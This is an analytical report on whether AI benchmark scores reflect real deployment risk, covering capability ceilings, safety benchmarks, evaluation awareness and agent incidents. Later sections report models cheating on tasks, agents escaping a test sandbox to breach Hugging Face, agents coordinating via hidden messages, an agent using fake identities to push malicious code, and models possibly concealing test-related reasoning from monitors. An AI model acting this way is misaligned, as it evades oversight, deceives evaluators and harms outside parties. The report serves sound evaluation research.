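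OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

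OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it has a good argument for its settings: they are the ones its products use, so they are closer to what users get. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. News reports made an unfair one when they set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this too. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol.

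The Standard harness is better for ranking models, but testers trying to rule out a danger need the strongest harness they can find, because a criminal has no reason to use a weak one. With a weaker harness, a model might score low on a dangerous-capability test only because the software kept making it lose track of the task.

### Faulty questions

A score can also stop rising because the benchmark has errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes automated tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

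That is at least 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that wrote correct code for every problem but failed all the faulty tests would score at most 83.6%. To score higher, it would have to match what a faulty test requires, either by luck or because the answer was in its training data. OpenAI found signs that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Because faulty tests lower the score and contamination raises it, the score alone doesn't show whether it understates or overstates a model's ability.

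OpenAI suggested that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and found faults in about 30% of its tasks. If every faulty task rejected correct code, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%, and anyone using the benchmark to rule out a danger would think a model was further from being dangerous than it was.

Better documentation would make such errors easier to find. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. They report that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's data, and when and how, and link this partly to the low status of data work among machine-learning researchers.

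### METR's time horizon

One way to avoid a fixed ceiling is to report the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not the percentage it gets right. METR does this with its 50% time horizon. It measures how long people take to complete various software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

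METR's standard method assumes that the odds of success fall steadily each time the length of the task doubles:

log-odds of success = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 4 hours and b is 0.6, the model succeeds on about 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks.

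A model's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR needs long enough tasks to measure it. METR's progress report for February 2026 notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR released a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, but METR (2026) acknowledged that even this had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. It adds that most of these were cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies train for anyway.

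The assumption about difficulty is also questionable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without that assumption. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

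The human times are also uncertain, because METR has few attempts at some tasks and had to estimate the time where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 11.3 hours could then mean anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the individual estimates, which are needed to judge whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

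### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three results, one for each way it scored these attempts.

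| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The interval is so wide because METR had no data for several of the long tasks after it excluded the cheating attempts.

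None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task may have been able to do it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. But the ability to get around a test's rules is itself relevant to someone worried about computer attacks.

METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

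METR has since tried to extend the measure. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

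### When high scores overstate the danger

Those results suggest that automatically scored benchmarks may overstate how capable models are at messier work. Ramez Naam makes this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argues that the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter than METR's chart would predict, and that the gap is growing. He had little data from Anthropic, where METR found signs of a large acceleration, so his conclusion may not hold for every company.

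Biology provides a more direct test, because researchers have measured what people can do with AI's help. The Virology Capabilities Test contains difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Experts average 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%. That score might suggest that o3 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They attempted tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

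These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, which means AI could have cut the completion rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling these results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

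The trial is still decent evidence that a model with a high test score doesn't necessarily make beginners more dangerous. The test measures how a model answers well-formed questions. In a laboratory, a beginner also has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out the steps by hand. Anthropic notes in its Opus 5 system card that even expert researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model. But the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and could benefit more from the same answers.

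Its results also apply only to the models of mid-2025. A year later, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the virology test. Anyone can rerun such a test on the day a new model appears, but a laboratory trial takes months to organise, carry out and analyse, and by then companies have usually released better models.

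## Do scores on AI safety benchmarks reflect harm in use?

Safety benchmarks seem closer to deployment risk than capability benchmarks do because they count harmful behaviour directly. Most consist of a list of harms, a set of prompts for each harm, a judge (a person or another AI model) that marks the answers, and a rule that turns the marks into a score.

### From one prompt to a score

HarmBench is a set of 400 prompts on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and copyright. It is one of five benchmarks in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that Stewart, Botter and colleagues audited in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).

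Suppose a prompt asks for the full lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the model gives the first verse and summarizes the rest. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, mark the answer on a five-point scale. If the points are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and one judge gives full marks while the other takes off one point, the answer scores (1 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.875. HELM averages the scores for all the HarmBench prompts, then averages the result with the scores from four other benchmarks. If the five benchmarks count equally, this answer determines one two-thousandth of the model's final score.

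Stewart and colleagues used a stricter rule in their audit, passing an answer only if both judges gave it full marks. The song answer would fail, so the same behaviour can count as nearly perfect or as a failure depending on a scoring rule that few readers of the leaderboard will know about.

Under the strict rule, the 81 models on the leaderboard passed 67% of HarmBench prompts on average. On three other sets of harmful requests, they passed between 92% and 94%. Almost every model passed almost every prompt in those three sets, so the sets raise every model's average but do little to distinguish between models.

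HarmBench still separates models, but its score mixes several things. About half of its prompts are direct requests, a quarter hide the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. In this invented example, two models get the same score:

| | Direct (200) | In a scenario (100) | Copyright (100) | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 190 | 85 | 25 | 300 (75%) |
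| Model B | 130 | 75 | 95 | 300 (75%) |

A record company would prefer model B, and almost everyone else would prefer model A. To find out whether real models differ this way, Stewart and colleagues tried to predict which prompts each model would pass. When they assumed a single "refusal ability" per model, their best prediction gave the actual result a typical probability of about 72%. With a separate ability for each of the three kinds of prompt, the figure rose to about 77%. The improvement is modest but consistent, so the single score has some meaning but doesn't measure one trait.

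### What 210 benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind across the field. They coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand, so the counts are approximate.

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Test for harms that are already well understood | 170 |
| Search for new forms of anticipated harms | 33 |
| Treat a known machine-learning problem, such as distribution shift, as a safety risk | 5 |
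| Look for harms that nobody has anticipated | 2 |
| Use a fixed set of data | 186 |
| Test a single message and reply | 143 |
| Base their definitions on an established framework or standard | 79 |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 |
| Justify those levels | 14 |

The third row from the bottom matters most to someone who sees only the score, because they can easily mistake a benchmark that doesn't list its omissions for a test of safety in general. The number of single-message tests is also a concern, because such tests can miss a person who reveals distress gradually over an hour, or someone with bad intentions who splits a request into harmless-looking pieces.

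### From a failure rate to a risk

The earlier comparison of refusal rates with real chatbot conversations took account of how often people send each kind of request, but not of how much damage a bad answer does. To include that, Yu and colleagues calculate

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

Their copyright example uses a hypothetical platform where 1,000 users each send 10 queries a day. The platform runs GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that failed on 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright prompts when the prompts included jailbreaks (instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards).

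| Step | Estimate | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent | 10 per user per day | 3.65 million |
| Queries that use a jailbreak | 1% | 36,500 |
| Model fails | 0.6% | 219 |
| Copyright owner sues | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| Typical damages | $31,591 | About $14,000 |

Only the third row comes from the benchmark. If the platform grew to a million daily users, the expected harm would be a thousand times higher, but the benchmark score would stay the same.

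Most of the other inputs are guesses. The 1% includes jailbreaks unrelated to copyright but leaves out people who simply ask for protected text. The 0.2% is the ratio of American copyright lawsuits to takedown notices, which mostly have nothing to do with chatbots. The damages figure is a typical award, but an expected cost requires the mean, which a few huge awards raise. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, as the paper's cut-off points suggest, the mean is about 13 times the typical award and the yearly cost is closer to $180,000.

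Roel Dobbe, a researcher in system safety, objects that AI failures arise from interactions between people, institutions and software, which a chain of probabilities cannot represent. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. Their reply is convincing as long as nobody treats the $14,000 as a forecast. The calculation is most useful for showing which missing number matters most.

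Yu and colleagues' second example compares current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote scenarios about American teenagers' mental health and had an AI judge assess whether the models' replies met a standard for good support. On scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short in 12.5% of cases. But far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude, so the researchers estimate about 46,200 such conversations a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude. After weighting by severity and by how far the replies fell short, they estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm is about 14 times Claude's. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash fell short in only 9.7% of cases, but they estimate that its potential harm is about seven times Claude's, mainly because more teenagers use it.

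GPT-5.6 Sol had about twenty times as many of these conversations as Claude but only 14 times the potential harm, so Claude's replies must have been somewhat worse on average by this measure, even though the two failure rates were equal. Total harm would matter to a health ministry deciding where to intervene first, while a parent choosing a chatbot for one child would care about the quality of each reply. Both comparisons depend on the AI judge, which agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items.

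### When the language of hate changes

Hate speech is especially prone to concept shift. In Britain, "gammon" used to mean only ham but is now also a political insult. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested whether fixed benchmarks of hate speech still identify the best models when language changes in this way. In two new tests, they asked 20 language models, from small research models to GPT-4o, to classify texts as respectful or toxic.

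- The first used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and scored each model separately for every year, then averaged the years.
- The second used 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in one word, which a newly coined word or meaning replaced in the second version. A reliable model should classify both versions the same way, but 6 of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs.

The researchers also ran four established benchmarks and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. The eight correlations between an established benchmark and a new test ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and seven were negative. Correlations among the established benchmarks averaged 0.36.

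These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 models. A good rank on a fixed test was little help in predicting a good rank on the new ones, but all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the study doesn't show that the best models on fixed tests are worse on changing language. Rankings on the established benchmarks didn't match each other closely either, so the passage of time may explain only part of the mismatch.

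Di Bonaventura and colleagues also report that most models got worse at detecting hateful posts over the years. GPT-4o's score for hateful posts, which combines how many it finds with how often the posts it flags are hateful, fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. But the mix of posts seems to have changed too. One small model did not correctly identify any hateful posts in any year. If it labeled every post harmless, its scores on the harmless posts imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% to about 29%.

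That alone would lower GPT-4o's score, just as a positive result from a rapid test becomes less reliable when an infection gets rarer. Based on rates calculated from the published scores, GPT-4o found about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. Distribution shift therefore probably caused most of its apparent decline, and concept shift a smaller part.

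### Do safety scores mainly measure capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this combined score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

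Many of the correlations were high. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers used to test how well models follow human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average correlation of about 0.68 between capability benchmarks. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

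A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But such a model can also do more damage when someone uses it to cause harm. If a benchmark mostly measures dangerous mistakes, its score will improve while the risk of misuse grows, much as the number of wells in Bangladesh rose along with exposure to arsenic.

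The models in that study are now old, and later results are less uniform. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a set of prompts about suicide and self-harm on three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 12% of the prompts, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%, so newer models weren't automatically safer. The HarmBench audit also complicates the 2024 method. If a score mixes several abilities, some could improve with capability while others get worse, and a single correlation would hide this.

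### Comparisons with real conversations

Few studies compare safety scores with what happens in actual use, and the main ones from 2025 and 2026 measure model behaviour rather than harm to people. The most direct comparison, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

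OpenAI's system cards report scores on Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Researchers checked whether changes in these scores from one model to the next predicted changes in the rate of the same misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Changes in the scores predicted the direction correctly in 7 of them, about as many as expected by chance.

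They compared the Challenging Prompts with a method they call deployment simulation. They took recent conversations, deleted the old model's last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and counted how often it misbehaved. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases. With so few cases, the true accuracy of the Challenging Prompts could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%, but the difference between the two methods is still large.

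How OpenAI chose the prompts probably explains part of the failure. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1% of all prompts, but on different ones. On a test made up of prompts the old model failed, the new model will look almost perfect even though it is no safer.

For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, a kind of cheating, per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. An AI model also did all the grading, and the data left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

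Other researchers would find it hard to repeat the study because outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues found that public conversations from WildChat could partly replace them, but gave weaker predictions.

Stamatis and colleagues had access to real conversations because several of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. They first ran four published tests on Ash and six general-purpose models. All seven scored close to 100% on two of the tests. On a third, the general-purpose models gave harmful answers to between 18% and 52% of prompts, compared with 6.2% for Ash. Someone who had seen only one of the first two tests would have concluded that all seven were safe.

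The team then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Clinicians found 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Ash's separate safety filter had missed. The chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that an AI judge had flagged, but clinicians found no such risk in 264 of the 800. Among the 80 conversations that the filter missed, the failure rate was about 4%.

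Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash offered resources in all six. The paper correctly calculates that failures affect at most 0.5% of all conversations, but 99% of the sample didn't need crisis resources. For people at risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

The audit covered only Ash, so it can't show whether the published tests rank products correctly. It did find that one user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and that the safety filter didn't react when the user later wrote only in that code. A list of prompts would probably have missed this.

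Other recent work gives partial evidence that benchmark scores can miss harm in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from real questions to chatbots. Models trained to detect harm in older datasets did poorly on it.

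*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies a safety scale to real health conversations from four countries. One researcher read a sample and found a specific failure in all 128 conversations that the AI judge had labelled high-risk. This is good evidence that the high-risk labels were justified, but nobody followed up the patients, and the study presents its scores as measures of risk, not actual harm.

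Incident reports record actual harm, but they don't show how common it is. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that work inside companies, draws on 37 public incidents to design its tasks and warns that these don't establish how often such events happen. Calculating a rate would also require the number of times similar systems did the same work without trouble, which companies rarely publish.

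### What fixed safety tests are good for

A fixed test can still be useful when its score is a poor estimate of harm in use. A developer can run the same prompts on every version of a model, and a sudden change is a reason to investigate. For example, the rate of harmful answers about suicide and self-harm rose from 12% for GPT-5 to 44% for GPT-5.1, and a developer can see that something got worse without knowing how many users send such prompts. The scores do need room to rise or fall, and the two saturated tests in the same study did not show the change.

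Comparing developers also depends on fixed prompts. OpenAI's conversations differ from Anthropic's, so rates measured in each company's traffic partly reflect who its customers are. Giving both companies' models the same questions and the same judge removes that difference. People outside the companies can run public benchmarks but not most studies of real use. According to Eriksson and colleagues, developers consider benchmarks cheap enough to run regularly during development, before a model has users to observe.

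*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that people should work out which claims a test can support before rejecting it. In the earlier example, a model that fails on 1% of prompts had a 5% chance of a perfect score on a 300-prompt test. With 520 prompts, the chance drops to about 0.5%. The paper argues that existing public benchmarks could already be large enough to support a formal safety claim about common harms.

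The advantage of fixed tests is clearest for rare but severe harms. If one conversation in ten million contains a serious request for help with a biological weapon, a sample of 1.3 million conversations will probably contain none, but a tester can put that request to a model in a hundred different ways in an afternoon. For this reason, Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for extreme cases, even though their results for the Challenging Prompts were poor.

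## What happens to test results when AI systems become agents or keep changing after release?

A developer tests one version of a model, in one setting, on one date. Using the result as an indicator of deployment risk requires assuming that the model and the setting will stay much the same. This involves four main assumptions.

| Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|
| People will use the same model that the developer tested | The model keeps learning from its users |
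| The model acts in a test as it would in use | It recognises the test |
| Short exchanges represent its work | It works alone for hours or days |
| Nothing it does in the test affects anyone outside | It has internet access, or gains it |

A chatbot that only answered questions met these conditions fairly well, but an agent that runs commands on a computer can violate several at once without anyone being able to tell from its score.

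### Models that learn after release

Companies today train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), test it and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that safety tests rely heavily on the weights staying frozen. Conversations with users don't change the weights, and a chatbot that remembers someone's name is only looking it up. When the company wants to change the weights, it can repeat its tests before releasing the new version.

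The analysis uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals, and most of them are security professionals with a good reason for asking. CodeBot learns that people who object usually have legitimate reasons, so it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

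Suppose, using invented numbers, that CodeBot wrongly helps with 2% of malicious requests on the day of the test, and that this share rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. After six months it would be 4.6%, more than twice the published figure. Any steady drift would make a test result less accurate every week.

Testing more often would only partly help, because CodeBot would also learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without getting safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version and retesting it automatically if it exceeds the limits. Developers could also log what a model learns, or keep the parts that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. But a drift limit needs its own indicator, and the size of the change in the weights may be a poor one, because a small change might remove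 refusals while a large one might leave them intact.

According to the analysis, none of these proposals is fully developed, and learning of this kind is probably still quite far off for leading models. This is therefore mostly a problem to prepare for.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. In the simplest case,

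measured failure rate = share of tests it recognises × failure rate when it does + share it doesn't recognise × failure rate when it doesn't

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in real use and never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 2.5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the developer will measure 0.5% and report a fivefold improvement, although the failure rate in real use is still 5%.

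Tests can also overstate risk. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a test because it has inferred that its actions there have no consequences.

Researchers gave 12 models 746 recorded conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each conversation, such as whether it was part of a real task or an assessment. They then calculated how often a model would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each did better than the same company's older ones.

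This measures what models can detect when asked, which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted. The scores also depend on which real conversations the researchers choose. In a separate experiment, all six models rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as more like real use than other models' conversations, so some of what they detect may be writing style.

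### What models write about being tested

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports these counts for part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, which check whether a model lies, cheats or disobeys, and stayed at zero on capability tests.

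This happened while OpenAI was training the model to be more capable, before any safety training. Nobody had trained it on alignment tests, so it didn't learn to recognise them by practising on them.

How reasoning about tests affects behaviour is less clear. Earlier work on the finished o3 showed that this reasoning changed how often the model misbehaved. But during the training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, misbehaviour on many of the alignment tests stayed high or increased. A model can therefore reason that it may be in a test and still fail, sometimes because it misjudges what the testers want.

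Figures for newer models don't show a simple trend:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast.
- Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did.
- For Claude Opus 4.8, two measures disagree about whether such remarks became more common, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*.
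- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely few such remarks in its tests, which look for models that exploit loopholes.

When a model's written reasoning mentions tests less often, the model might have stopped thinking about them or only stopped writing about them. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between late capability training and release, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether o3 became more honest or just less open about its reasoning.

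Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. They recorded each model's internal activity when it was told it was talking to a real user and when it was told it was talking to an AI evaluator, then used the difference to classify other prompts. In every model, this separated test questions from real ones better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale as before. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test.

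The internal signal also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. Models may often recognise tests without saying so, or the signal may partly reflect style, because maths problems and trick questions don't read like ordinary chats. Either way, the number of remarks is a poor estimate of how often models recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

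Such reasoning is much rarer in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled, and in about 0.01% of conversations in which OpenAI's staff used its coding agent. These rates come from different models and can't be compared exactly with the 20.6%, but they suggest that models reason differently in alignment tests and in ordinary work. This is a reason to build tests from real conversations, like the deployment simulations that OpenAI compared with its Challenging Prompts.

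### Tasks that last for hours

The invented company whose customers moved from chat to agent tasks had the wrong mix of cases in its test. Long tasks cause a further problem, because a model gets many more chances to do something harmful. If each action has a chance p of being harmful, and the actions are independent, then

chance of at least one harmful action in n actions = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action independently has a 0.01% chance of causing a problem, a test of three actions has only a 0.03% chance of revealing one. Over 5,000 actions, the chance rises to 39%. METR's time horizons measure how long a task a model can complete, but not what else it does while working on the task.

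Actions are rarely independent in practice, and a model that keeps trying after a failure may become more dangerous over time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it was told to share its results only on an internal channel, but spent an hour finding a way to publish them on a public website.

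A test or filter that judges one action at a time can approve every step an agent takes towards a harmful result, because each step can look harmless on its own.

OpenAI says that its existing tests hadn't captured these failures. Staff noticed the behaviour during limited, monitored internal use, and OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

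OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay, which used situations it already knew about. Its observations after restoring access are better evidence. It saw no serious circumvention for several weeks, although only a small group of users had access.

### The Hugging Face incident

The new monitor covered staff use of the model. But on the day OpenAI published its account, the company was learning that other models had caused far more serious trouble during tests.

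In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages and shared what they found.

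The test was ExploitGym, which scores how well models attack software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An unsolved task scores zero whether the agent gives up or breaks into another company while looking for the answer, so the score on these tasks contained no information about the most dangerous behaviour in the test.

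The successes were misleading too. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring didn't check how they got it. These agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring would check their method.

The warnings came from people and security tools. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The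 account of the earlier warnings therefore depends mainly on OpenAI.

OpenAI already had a monitor that reads models' reasoning. It covered many of the company's training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. When OpenAI later ran its current monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This test was done in hindsight, with a monitor that OpenAI had improved using what it learned from the incident.

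After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it during ExploitGym. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so the incident doesn't show that ChatGPT's users faced the same danger. Identical weights can therefore produce very different risks, and even a frozen model's test results may not hold if someone changes the instructions or software around it.

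### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

A week after OpenAI traced its incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar one. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that seven models attempted 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute has found no resulting harm.

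The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

(The 9 and the 44 are calculated from the institute's totals.) These results don't show that Mythos 5 does this in a fifth of such tasks, because the runs weren't independent. One agent was responsible for most of the activity, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

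Earlier tests had given a partial warning. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it knew they were wrong. The card also rated the model's overall behaviour as about equal to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of most earlier Claude models. What happened six weeks later was closer to the description of reckless actions than to the overall rating, which alone would have led readers to expect little trouble.

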